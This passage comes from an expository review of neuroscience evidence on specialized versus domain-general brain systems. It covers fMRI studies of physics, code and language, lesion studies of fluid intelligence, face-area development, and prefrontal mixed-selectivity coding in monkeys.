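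The reverse test shows more overlap. The team sorted the physics regions into eight groups by location, and six of the groups responded more when the memory task, which involved remembering squares on a grid, became harder. In every physics region except one at the front of the left frontal lobe, the hard memory task produced at least as much activity as predicting the fall. Regions with such strong responses to the memory task are hardly domain-specific in the way the language regions are.

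Kean and colleagues argue that the physics and multiple-demand systems are partly separate, because their detailed maps differ. Individual maps from the physics task had an average correlation of 0.33 with a typical physics map, but only 0.08 with a typical multiple-demand map. Individual maps from the memory task had average correlations of 0.43 with the multiple-demand map and 0.08 with the physics map.

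Subtracting an equally hard colour task removes any shared effort from the physics maps. They would therefore differ from a map of general effort even if the multiple-demand network worked hard during both tasks. The maps show that physical prediction requires something extra, but not that people can do it without the multiple-demand network. The physics maps had no overlap with the language network and almost none with the regions for thinking about other people's minds.

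Behavioural tests also suggest that intuitive physics is a distinct ability. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, found that people who did well on one physics task tended to do well on others, even when the scenes were very different. A single ability, distinct from spatial reasoning, explained the results well. Still, two abilities can vary separately between people even if they depend on some of the same brain tissue.

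### Computer code

Like language, computer code combines symbols according to a grammar and can express an unlimited number of meanings, and programmers write it partly for other people to read. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether understanding code uses the language network.

Researchers scanned 24 people who knew Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language designed for young children. Participants read short problems and predicted the result. Each problem had one version in code and another in ordinary sentences, and each person saw only one version of a given problem. For example, adding the first three numbers in a list requires the same arithmetic whether the instructions are in Python or English. Comparing brain responses to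 the two versions therefore helps separate reading code from solving the problem it describes.

The multiple-demand network responded more to the code than to the sentences in both experiments. This can't simply reflect time spent on the task, because people generally took longer over the sentences. The language network responded more to the sentences. It responded no more to ScratchJr than to nonwords, but it responded somewhat to Python. The English words in the Python code don't explain that response, since replacing them with Japanese words made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues think the response probably came from solving the problems rather than from reading the code.

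In a comment published with *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, a reviewer objected that the comparison between code and language was too loose. If using stored elements and rules for combining them were enough to make a skill similar to language, many areas of thought would qualify. If the reviewer is right, the result is less surprising than it first appears, but it still shows that having a grammar is not enough to engage the language network.

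Reading code activated most of the multiple-demand network, but no part of the network was specialized for code. Ivanova and colleagues found no code-specific response in other regions either, so they infer that the network must also store what programmers know about code. If they are right, this general system stores knowledge as well as managing knowledge kept elsewhere. But the participants had been programming for only about six years on average, and a specialized region might appear with more experience. A scanner could also miss smaller groups of specialized neurons.

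### Where specialized regions come from

Training produces most of the specialization in an artificial network that starts with random weights, whereas genes might produce it in a brain region. The analogy works better if experience also shapes specialized brain regions, and the clearest evidence that it does comes from reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for it.

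Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 had never learned to read and 22 had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to written words. Those who learned as adults showed this effect too, so the region's preference for words must come from learning.

The region appears in roughly the same place in different people, and experience alone does not explain this. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, the future word region did not yet respond more strongly to words than to other things, but its connections to the rest of the brain already predicted where that response would develop in each child. Existing connections seem to influence where the region develops, while reading determines what it specializes in. Those connections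 may themselves depend on earlier experience, such as learning to talk.

The brain's response to faces is harder to interpret because faces have mattered throughout human evolution and nearly everyone sees them from birth. According to the expertise account, the face area distinguishes between similar members of any category a person knows very well, and faces are the category in which nearly everyone is an expert. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* cites studies that found stronger responses in the area among people with expertise in cars, birds or chess. Training people to recognise "greebles", a family of invented objects, had a similar effect.

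Critics reply that greebles look rather like faces, a possibility that *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* raises in its title. Car experts may also just pay closer attention to cars. Even if these critics are right, the face area could still result from experience. The expertise account concerns what the area does in adults, and a region that processes only faces might have come to do so through years of looking at them.

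Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) tested the role of experience directly in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*. They raised three macaques without letting them see faces, and the caretakers wore masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face regions, but they developed regions for other categories, and the basic maps of their visual field were normal. Normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, while the deprived monkeys did not and looked more at hands.

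Arcaro's team proposed that an infant is born with a map of the visual field but no template for faces. In their account, where the infant looks determines which images reach which part of the map, and face regions develop where faces regularly appear. The results show that seeing faces is necessary for these regions either to form or to survive, but they don't show which, because a weak face region present at birth might disappear without use.

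Other evidence suggests that some preference for faces is innate. Yoichi Sugita (2008) also raised monkeys without exposure to faces and found that they preferred looking at faces the first time they saw pictures of them. This conflicts with the later result. Human newborns are also sensitive to faces. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* suggests that structures beneath the cortex make newborns look at faces, giving the cortex the experience it needs to specialize. An innate preference for faces would therefore not require an innate face area.

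Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught people who had been blind since early life to recognise simple drawings of faces from sounds that encoded the shapes. These sounds activated the left fusiform face area more than sounds for other shapes did. The area can therefore develop a preference for faces without ordinary visual experience. But the experiment does not show that the preference can develop without any experience, because the participants had learned to recognise the sounds, and blind people also know the shape of a face by touch.

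Experience seems to play a large part in producing the brain's specialized visual regions, but it acts on a brain that already has connections, maps and perhaps preferences about where to look. A standard artificial network starts with an architecture, but usually with nothing as specific as an infant's tendency to look at faces. If the network still develops face units, that would show that specialization in general does not require such a tendency, but it would not show how the human face area develops.

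### The case for neural reuse

Some researchers think the search for specialized regions is misguided. *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness* states their view that most parts of the brain serve several functions, and that specificity comes from how those parts work together during a task. In *Neural Reuse*, Michael Anderson (2010) argued in detail that evolution and learning tend to put existing circuits to new uses rather than build a new circuit for each skill.

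Anderson's evidence included 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11. One of Anderson's examples was Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, which also responds when people prepare, imagine or imitate movements.

However, this count pooled results from many people within large anatomical regions, so the earlier objection about averaging applies. For example, *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* divided Broca's area separately in each person and found one part that responded selectively to language and another that responded to many demanding tasks.

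The idea of reuse during learning still holds despite this objection. The visual word form area develops in cortex that could not have evolved for reading, and programmers use the multiple-demand network to understand code. The stronger claim, that most regions of the adult brain serve several functions at once, fits some regions better than others. Most of the physics regions respond strongly to a spatial memory task even when researchers locate the regions in each person separately, while the main language regions have remained selective in the same kind of test.

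## Brain damage, stimulation and ageing

Studies of people with brain damage can test whether hard thinking needs the multiple-demand network or merely activates it. If the network is necessary for solving new problems, people who lose part of it should get worse at solving them, while people with similar damage elsewhere should not.

### Damage to the multiple-demand network

Researchers have long linked frontal lobe damage to a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge. But the frontal lobes contain language regions as well as multiple-demand regions, and some philosophers and psychologists believe that people do complex thinking in language. The loss might therefore come from damage to the language regions.

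*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) compared the two explanations in 80 patients with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain. A localizer can't find a region that an injury has destroyed, so the team used maps from healthy people. One map gave the share of 63 people in whom each voxel responded more to a hard spatial memory task than to an easy one. The other gave the share of 220 people in whom each voxel responded more to sentences than to nonwords. A damaged voxel that belonged to a network in 40% of healthy people counted as 0.4 of a voxel. For each map, the team added up these shares across a patient's damaged voxels to estimate how much of that network the patient had lost.

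The team also had to estimate how well each patient would have done before the injury. They gave 33 healthy people two sets of puzzles, one with geometric figures and one with groups of letters, and calculated how well age and a reading test predicted the scores. A patient's loss was the gap between the predicted score and the actual one.

Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. Damage to the language network had almost no correlation with the loss of fluid intelligence (0.04). The correlation for the multiple-demand network was slightly stronger (−0.34) when the team used a map based on the seven tasks described earlier.

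A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. Some of the rest must be noise, because age and reading give just a rough estimate of a patient's earlier ability. In healthy people, they explained only about half of the variation in puzzle scores.

Woolgar and colleagues found the opposite pattern for verbal fluency, which they measured by asking people for as many words as possible beginning with F, A or S. Damage to the language network predicted lower fluency (−0.28), and damage to the multiple-demand network did not (0.17, in the direction of better fluency). They call the two results a double dissociation.

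The finding that multiple-demand damage did not predict a loss of fluency is the less secure half of that dissociation. Before testing fluency, the team removed the part of each score that fluid intelligence could predict. If multiple-demand damage reduces fluency by reducing fluid intelligence, this step would have hidden the effect. The problem doesn't affect the more important half, that language damage did not predict a loss of fluid intelligence.

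### The case for a right frontal system

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, reached a different conclusion with a larger sample. They tested 165 healthy people and 227 patients with damage on only one side of the brain. Each person was given 12 matrix puzzles, which involve choosing the missing piece of a pattern.

| Group | People | Average score out of 12 |
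|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.14 |

Patients with left or right frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage. Patients with damage elsewhere did not differ significantly from healthy people. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the scores.

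That last result is weaker than it seems. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, leaving only 23 for comparison. The team also measured extent as the percentage of a patient's damage that fell inside the network, so a tiny injury wholly inside it scores 100%, far higher than a huge injury that destroys most of the network and much else. Woolgar's team estimated the amount of network tissue lost, which is a better test of whether the network is necessary. When Cipolotti's team analysed the network's parts separately, damage to one part, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores.

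The two groups disagree more seriously about the parietal lobe. Woolgar and colleagues reported in 2010, from the same 80 patients, that damage to the frontal or parietal lobes predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the temporal lobes did not. Among the patients with parietal damage, the correlation with damage to the network was −0.65. But Cipolotti and colleagues count only nine such patients in that sample. In their own study, they had 20 patients with damage to one parietal lobe and found a correlation of −0.06. They add that among the 44 patients with frontal damage in the earlier sample, the link was not significant after accounting for damage outside the network.

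The larger parietal sample deserves more weight, but it may leave out some of the people with the most serious right parietal injuries. Cipolotti's team excluded people with neglect, a loss of attention to one side of space that often follows right parietal damage. They also studied only people with damage to one side of the brain. The multiple-demand network has parts on both sides, so an intact parietal lobe might partly make up for a damaged one.

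*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) also supports the multiple-demand network. In 32 patients, damage to the network correlated with IQ on a puzzle test at −0.53. Nine of the patients had also been in the earlier sample, but the correlation was still −0.39 without them. John Duncan, who proposed the network, was an author of both this study and Woolgar's, so the positive results do not come from entirely independent groups.

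*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from Cipolotti's group, tested other kinds of reasoning. In one task, people saw sets of coloured numbers and had to choose the one that followed the same abstract rule as the examples. Patients with right frontal damage answered 63% correctly, compared with 73% for patients with left frontal damage, 77% for those with damage further back and 79% for healthy people.

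In another task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, if Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, it is impossible to tell which of the two women does better. On problems like this, the right frontal group answered 48% correctly and the left frontal group 66%. The groups did not differ significantly when the statements determined the answer. Mole and colleagues suggest that the right frontal lobe helps people keep several new pieces of information in mind at once.

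Patients with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal damage on verbal fluency and on the Stroop colour-naming task. The Stroop task was one of the seven that activated the same voxels in healthy people, so brain damage affects some tasks differently even though brain imaging had grouped them together.

This may be only because the Stroop task involves words and the left hemisphere usually handles language. But language can't explain all the differences between the two sides, since Cipolotti's right frontal patients also did worse than the left frontal group on a verbal test in which people have to suppress the obvious ending of a sentence. The frontal lobes may instead contain several general processes that healthy people use together on most hard tasks.

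Evidence from brain damage supports the view that some frontal regions are necessary for solving many kinds of new problems. There is much weaker evidence that frontal and parietal regions form a single system that needs both parts to work.

### General losses and everyday tasks

A mild loss of a general ability can look like several specific losses. Suppose a patient does badly at sorting cards by a changing rule, at verbal fluency and at joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The patient may have three separate impairments, or may find all new problems harder. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies of people with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia that favour the second explanation. In these studies, patients and healthy people no longer differed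 on the three tests after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence.

This does not hold in every sample. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients*, Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) found that patients with frontal damage still did worse at verbal fluency and the Stroop task after the same adjustment. Their fluency deficit was almost three times as large as their deficit in fluid intelligence, so a general loss is unlikely to explain all of it.

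Some of the patients' everyday problems also seem to involve more than a loss of fluid intelligence. In one task, Smith and colleagues asked people to imagine trying out for a hotel job. They had nine minutes to divide as equally as possible among three paper-sorting jobs, and could check a clock that otherwise faced away from them. Patients missed the ideal division by a total of 335 seconds on average, and healthy people by 158. Patients also took longer and made more mistakes when they answered questions about social and practical situations in short stories. In a third test, they were slow to switch tasks after a long run of the same one.

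All these differences remained after the researchers adjusted for IQ. Performance on the tests was not significantly related to damage in the multiple-demand network or the default mode network. People who did badly on one test did not generally do badly on the others, as they would be expected to if the tests depended on a single ability for managing everyday life. Smith's team suggest that such tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them.

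With only 32 patients, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Correlations between damage to the multiple-demand network and poor performance on the hotel and story tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.28, nearly as large as the correlation Woolgar's team found for fluid intelligence in 80 people. The network may well contribute to everyday tasks even if damage to it is not the main reason patients fail them.

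### Reasoning after severe language loss

Woolgar's team excluded people with obvious aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, so their results can't show whether people can reason after losing most of their language. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia who had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do arithmetic in which order mattered, such as subtracting a larger number from a smaller one, and could solve problems with brackets.

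In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this work to logic. They tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the brain's language areas. Both had severe trouble with grammar and often could not tell who had splashed whom in the sentence "The diver splashed the dolphin."

In one task, the men saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On matrix puzzles, both men scored well above the average for their age, with 25 and 26 correct out of 30.

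Other researchers have found that people with worse aphasia tend to reason worse, which might suggest that reasoning needs language. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring regions along with the language areas, so both abilities can fail together even if neither depends on the other. Damage to neighbouring regions is a harder way to explain a person who loses language but can still reason, so even two such people are strong evidence that reasoning does not depend on language. Still, both men had learned to reason with the help of language long before their injuries, and a child who never acquired language might learn to reason less well.

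The same study scanned healthy people. Finding number rules and solving matrix puzzles both activated the multiple-demand network. Unexpectedly, the network responded no more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, although people took longer over the hard ones and made more mistakes. Other frontal and parietal areas did respond more to the hard syllogisms. S.A. and G.S. could not do the syllogisms, which were written in words, so the evidence that this kind of deduction does not need the language network comes only from imaging.

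### Face blindness and stimulation

People with acquired prosopagnosia, or face blindness, lose the ability to recognise familiar faces after brain damage. Bruno Rossion and colleagues (2003) studied one such woman, P.S., who could still recognise objects. Morris Moscovitch and colleagues (1997) studied a man, C.K., with the opposite pattern. He had great difficulty reading and recognising objects, but recognised upright faces normally. When he looked at paintings of faces made from fruit and vegetables, he readily saw the face but had trouble making out the food.

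Together the two cases form a double dissociation between faces and objects, but they do not show that face recognition depends only on the fusiform face area. P.S. had damage further back on the right side and in the left fusiform gyrus. Her right fusiform face area had survived and still responded more to faces than to objects, but this was evidently not enough for her to recognise people.

Face blindness can also be used to test the expertise account of the face area. Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues (2014) trained two people with acquired prosopagnosia to recognise greebles, the invented objects from the imaging studies described earlier. Both learned to do this as well as healthy people did, even though they remained severely impaired at recognising faces. This kind of expertise, at least, does not seem to need the processes they had lost.

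Direct electrical stimulation lets researchers briefly disturb one region of an otherwise working brain and see what changes. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In one such patient, Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) passed a current between two electrodes over face-selective areas of the right fusiform gyrus. The patient said the face of the person in front of him had changed into somebody else's. The current had much less effect on how he saw objects.

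In a later study of ten patients, Vinitha Rangarajan and colleagues (2014) found that stimulating the right fusiform gyrus often changed how faces looked, while stimulating the left mostly had other effects, such as flashes or speckles. Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) found that stimulation could make a patient see facial features on objects such as a box or a ball. This is stronger evidence than a distortion, because it suggests that activity in the area can produce the experience of a face. But few people have electrodes implanted in their brains, and the current may also affect connected regions.

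### Damage that crosses borders and brains that adapt

Strokes follow blood vessels, so a region that contributes nothing to a task may appear necessary because it shares a blood supply with one that does. Cipolotti and colleagues tried to account for this by modelling the brain as a network of small pieces of tissue. One set of links recorded how often the same injury damaged neighbouring pieces, and another recorded how badly patients with those injuries did on the puzzles. This analysis again implicated mainly the right frontal lobe. Injuries can also cut the fibres between regions, and Woolgar and colleagues acknowledge that such damage probably affects fluid intelligence too.

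Even a large sample can't make up for tests that measure several things at once. In *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke*, Hartwigsen, Lim and colleagues (2024) studied 1,080 people about three months after a stroke. Poor language was associated mainly with damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes, as expected, and poor executive control mainly with damage at the back of the right hemisphere, particularly in the occipital lobe, which handles vision. But the tests of executive control included connecting dots on a page and copying a complex drawing, so people who had trouble seeing could have done badly even if their multiple-demand network was intact.

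Brains also reorganise after an injury. Woolgar's patients took their tests at least two years afterwards, by which time other regions might have taken over some of the lost functions. Tumours often grow slowly, which gives the brain time to adapt even before treatment. A normal score therefore doesn't prove that a region contributed nothing before the damage. In an artificial network, researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the remaining weights fixed after an ablation.

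### Ageing

Ageing affects the whole brain, but not every system equally. In August 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described a study by Anne Billot, Niharika Jhingan and colleagues at MIT and Boston University. The study compared people aged 17 to 39 with people aged 41 to 80. During a spatial memory task, the older group's multiple-demand network responded more weakly and over a smaller area, and activity in its parts was less synchronised.

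The researchers found no such differences in the language network when people listened to stories and read sentences. The network's responses to unfamiliar words and unusual grammar were similar in both age groups. In older people, it also showed no sign of the merging with the multiple-demand network that some neuroscientists had expected.

Ageing changes blood vessels, which can weaken the signal in a brain scan even if the neurons work as before. But a change throughout the brain would probably have affected the language network too, so these changes are unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they aged, so it can't show whether changes in the multiple-demand network cause the decline in problem solving that often comes with age. It also did not measure participants' language ability.

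Fedorenko, one of the study's senior authors, suggests that the language network benefits from a lifetime of accumulated knowledge, while the multiple-demand network is a flexible resource that does not accumulate knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study of programmers, in which Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues inferred that the multiple-demand network stores what people know about code. If they are right, older programmers might find code harder to read while their English does not decline.

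## Recordings from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Brain scans do not show whether the same neurons work on tasks as different as arithmetic and colour naming. Fine electrodes can address questions like this because they record the electrical impulses of individual cells. Researchers have done most of this work in macaques, usually in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer surface of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. The likely macaque counterpart of the human multiple-demand network is only a rough match, so the recordings are indirect evidence about people.

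### Adaptive coding

According to Stokes and colleagues (2017), about 30% of the neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex carry information about any given feature of the task in a typical experiment. The tasks are often highly artificial, so evolution is unlikely to have supplied that many cells for each one. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) say that a demanding task engages about 40% of the cells. They point out that if each cell could do only one job, two or three tasks would use up all the cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

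Duncan (2001), in *An adaptive coding model of neural function in prefrontal cortex*, proposed that neurons in large parts of the prefrontal cortex adapt their properties to carry only the information relevant to what the animal is doing. For example, a cell that distinguishes colours in one task might distinguish shapes in the next.

*Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2001) tested whether prefrontal neurons represent a distinction that an animal has newly learned. The researchers blended pictures of three cats and three dogs in varying proportions and trained two monkeys to treat anything more than half cat as a cat. A picture that was 60% cat belonged with the cats, although it looked more like a 60% dog than like some of the other cats. The monkeys saw one picture, waited a second, saw another, and released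 a lever if both belonged to the same category. They were right about 90% of the time, even for pictures close to the boundary.

Of 395 neurons, 253 responded to the first picture or during the wait, and 82 of those responded differently to cats and dogs. Among neurons that responded differently to different pictures, activity differed more between pictures on opposite sides of the cat-dog boundary than between pictures in the same category, by a factor of about 1.3 while the picture was visible and 1.5 during the wait. These differences can't reflect preparation for a movement. Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2002) explain in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* that the monkeys released the lever to signal "same category" rather than "cat", and could not know which response to make until the second picture appeared.

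The team then retrained one monkey to sort the same pictures into three new categories, each built around one cat and one dog, and recorded from 103 neurons in the same part of the brain. The neurons' activity no longer reflected the old division between cats and dogs, but during the wait it reflected the new categories.

This is good evidence that learning changes the neural code, but it doesn't show that any individual cell changed its function. The 103 neurons were a new sample from a single animal, and the change came after a period of retraining. *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* partly fills this gap by using a microscope to follow the same cells in mice throughout learning. Some cells that had not responded to the pictures became selective for a category. But researchers still disagree about how closely the mouse's prefrontal cortex corresponds to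 a monkey's.

Adaptive coding also has to work quickly, since people switch between tasks in seconds. In *Prefrontal Cortex Activity during Flexible Categorization*, Roy, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2010) trained two monkeys to sort the same pictures in two ways. The monkeys had to sort them into cats and dogs after a blue dot, and into two groups that each combined a cat with a dog after a red dot. Of 536 neurons, 157 distinguished the categories under only one scheme, while 38 did so under both, about as many as expected by chance.

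In a similar experiment from the same laboratory, many more neurons were involved in both tasks. Cromer, Roy and Miller (2010), in *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, had monkeys sort animals into cats and dogs, and cars into sports cars and sedans. Of 455 neurons, 167 distinguished the two kinds of animal, 173 distinguished the two kinds of car, and 104 did both. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect only about 64 neurons to have both.

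The results probably differ because of competition between categories. Under Roy's two schemes, every picture belonged to two categories, and a signal about the wrong one could lead the monkey to the wrong answer. Cromer's monkeys never had to classify a car as a cat or a dog, so the two distinctions did not compete. Cromer and colleagues therefore suggest that the demands of the task determine whether cells specialize. That fits both results, although the experiments used different animals and pictures, and neither varied competition on its own.

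Roy's result is evidence against the simplest version of adaptive coding, in which the same cells switch from one scheme to the other whenever the dot changes colour. Most cells stuck to one scheme, and their category signals weakened but did not disappear when that scheme was irrelevant.

Neural codes also change rapidly outside the prefrontal cortex. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face-selective cells in a visual area of the macaque's temporal lobe. The cells began with a code suited to detecting faces, then shifted together to one suited to telling individual faces apart. A region can evidently change how it represents its content and still be specialized for that content.

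### Mixed selectivity and what it makes possible

Many prefrontal neurons are hard to describe even within one task. A cell might respond to a red object only when the monkey has to remember it for later, and to a blue object only when it doesn't have to. Researchers had often recorded such cells but seldom analysed them until Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued, in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, that such mixed responses are useful.

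Let *a* be 1 if a picture is red and 0 if it isn't, and let *b* be 1 if the picture is square and 0 if it isn't. One neuron fires at rate *a* and another at rate *b*, so each is "pure". A third neuron, the linear readout, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. With both weights set to 1, the readout detects pictures that are red, square or both if its threshold is 0.5, and only red squares if its threshold is 1.5.

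No weights will let the readout detect pictures that are red or square but not both, a rule called exclusive-or. Call the weights *v* and *w* and the threshold *t*. The readout must not respond when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. It must respond to red alone and to square alone, so *v* and *w* must each exceed *t*. But then *v* + *w* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the readout also responds to red squares, which it shouldn't.

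A neuron with mixed selectivity that fires at rate *ab* responds only to red squares. Adding this neuron lets the readout compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

| Picture | *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither red nor square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right answer. The mixture has to be nonlinear, such as a product. A neuron that fired at rate *a* + *b* would also respond to both variables, but it wouldn't help the readout, which can already add the firing rates of the pure neurons.

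Geometrically, if each neuron's firing rate is an axis, the two pure neurons put the four kinds of picture at the corners of a square. The "exactly one" pictures sit at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The product neuron adds a third dimension to the code, lifting the red-square corner out of the plane so that a flat sheet can pass between the pairs.

There are 16 ways to divide four kinds of picture into "respond" and "stay silent". A linear readout of the flat square can perform 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With the third dimension it can perform all 16. In general, *c* conditions allow 2^*c* such classifications, and a linear readout can perform every one if the conditions spread out in *c* − 1 dimensions. If they fill only *d* dimensions, a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 puts the maximum at

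2 × [C(*c* − 1, 0) + C(*c* − 1, 1) + … + C(*c* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For four conditions in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

The gap widens quickly as tasks become more complex. In the experiment that Rigotti's team analysed, monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both in order. They then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects from a display by looking at them in the right order, depending on the version of the task. Twelve sequences and two versions make 24 conditions, which allow about 16.8 million classifications. If each neuron responded only to the version, the first object or the second object, the neurons' activity could fill at most seven dimensions, however many neurons there were. A linear readout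 could then perform at most about 780,000 classifications, less than 5% of the total.

Rigotti's team estimated the dimensionality of the prefrontal code by testing how many classifications a linear readout could perform from the recorded activity. The dimensionality was high, as the argument about nonlinear mixing predicts. After removing each cell's average preference for a given aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population, so the information must have been in how cells responded to combinations of task aspects.

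On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed. The objects could still be decoded from the activity about as well as on correct trials, so the monkeys had not simply failed to see them, but the nonlinear mixing was weaker. This suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, though it is only a correlation, and a lapse in attention might have caused both the collapse and the mistakes.

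*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result outside the prefrontal cortex, in mice that had to combine two cues by an exclusive-or rule to decide which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, cells carried 86% less information about the correct combination when the mice turned the wrong way. The mice completed these trials at about the usual speed, which makes it less likely that they had stopped paying attention.

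### The cost of extra dimensions

A code that can separate everything may be poor at representing what different situations have in common. In an extreme case, four neurons each respond to just one of the four kinds of picture. A linear readout can perform all 16 classifications. But if it learns to tell red from other colours using only pictures that aren't square, it will rely on the two neurons that respond to those pictures. Neither responds to squares, so the readout can't tell whether a square is red. With a pure colour neuron, the same training would have worked for squares too.

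Researchers apply this kind of test to real recordings by training a decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. If the decoder still works, the neurons represent the variable in a form that does not depend on the details that differ between those conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the method with a similar example of shapes and colours.

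A code can have some of both advantages if it keeps the two pure neurons and adds a product neuron that fires only half as strongly, at ½*ab*. A readout can still compute exclusive-or by giving the product neuron a weight of −4 instead of −2. Now suppose a colour readout learns only from squares, weighting each neuron by how much its firing differs between red squares and other squares. The totals are 1.25 for a red square and 0 for any other square, so the readout might set its threshold halfway, at 0.625. A red picture that isn't square scores 1, which is well above that. With the product neuron at full strength, the same picture would have landed exactly on the threshold. However, noise can more easily obscure the weaker product signal.

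Silvia Bernardi and colleagues found a balance of this kind in monkeys (*The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, 2020). The monkeys learned which of two actions to perform for each of four pictures, and which pictures led to a reward. The rules for all four pictures sometimes reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules applied. Decoders for several variables, including the current set of rules, worked in conditions they had not been trained on. But linear decoders could also separate the conditions in many other ways, which would have been impossible if the neural activity had encoded only those variables.

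The balance may also shift as an animal learns. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from 376 neurons in two macaques, starting on the first day of a new task. Each trial showed a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward and the other two combinations did not, so predicting the reward required computing the exclusive-or of colour and shape. The animals only had to keep looking at the screen. As they learned, they increasingly looked away on trials that would not be rewarded.

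At first, colour, shape and their combination were all easy to decode, and the cells' preferences looked like random mixtures. By the last stage of training, colour and shape had each become harder to decode, and so had the shape's width, which was never relevant to the reward. The combination that predicted the reward was still as easy to decode as before. When the experimenters introduced new colours and shapes, the code for reward on the new trials came to align with the code on the old ones.

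Duncan co-authored the study, and its results fit mixed selectivity early in learning and his hypothesis later. A high-dimensional mixture is useful while an animal doesn't yet know which combination matters. Once it knows, a code for the relevant combination is more robust and easier to reuse. The electrodes sampled different neurons in each session, so the study tracks the population rather than individual cells. The monkeys also had only one task to master, and an animal that must keep switching among tasks may have more reason to keep the extra dimensions.

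### Reusing parts of a task

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain builds different tasks from the same parts. They trained two monkeys on three tasks with pictures that varied in colour and shape.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
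| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

The C1 task uses the same judgement as C2 and the same eye movements as S1. The monkeys got no signal when the task changed, so they had to work it out from which answers earned juice.

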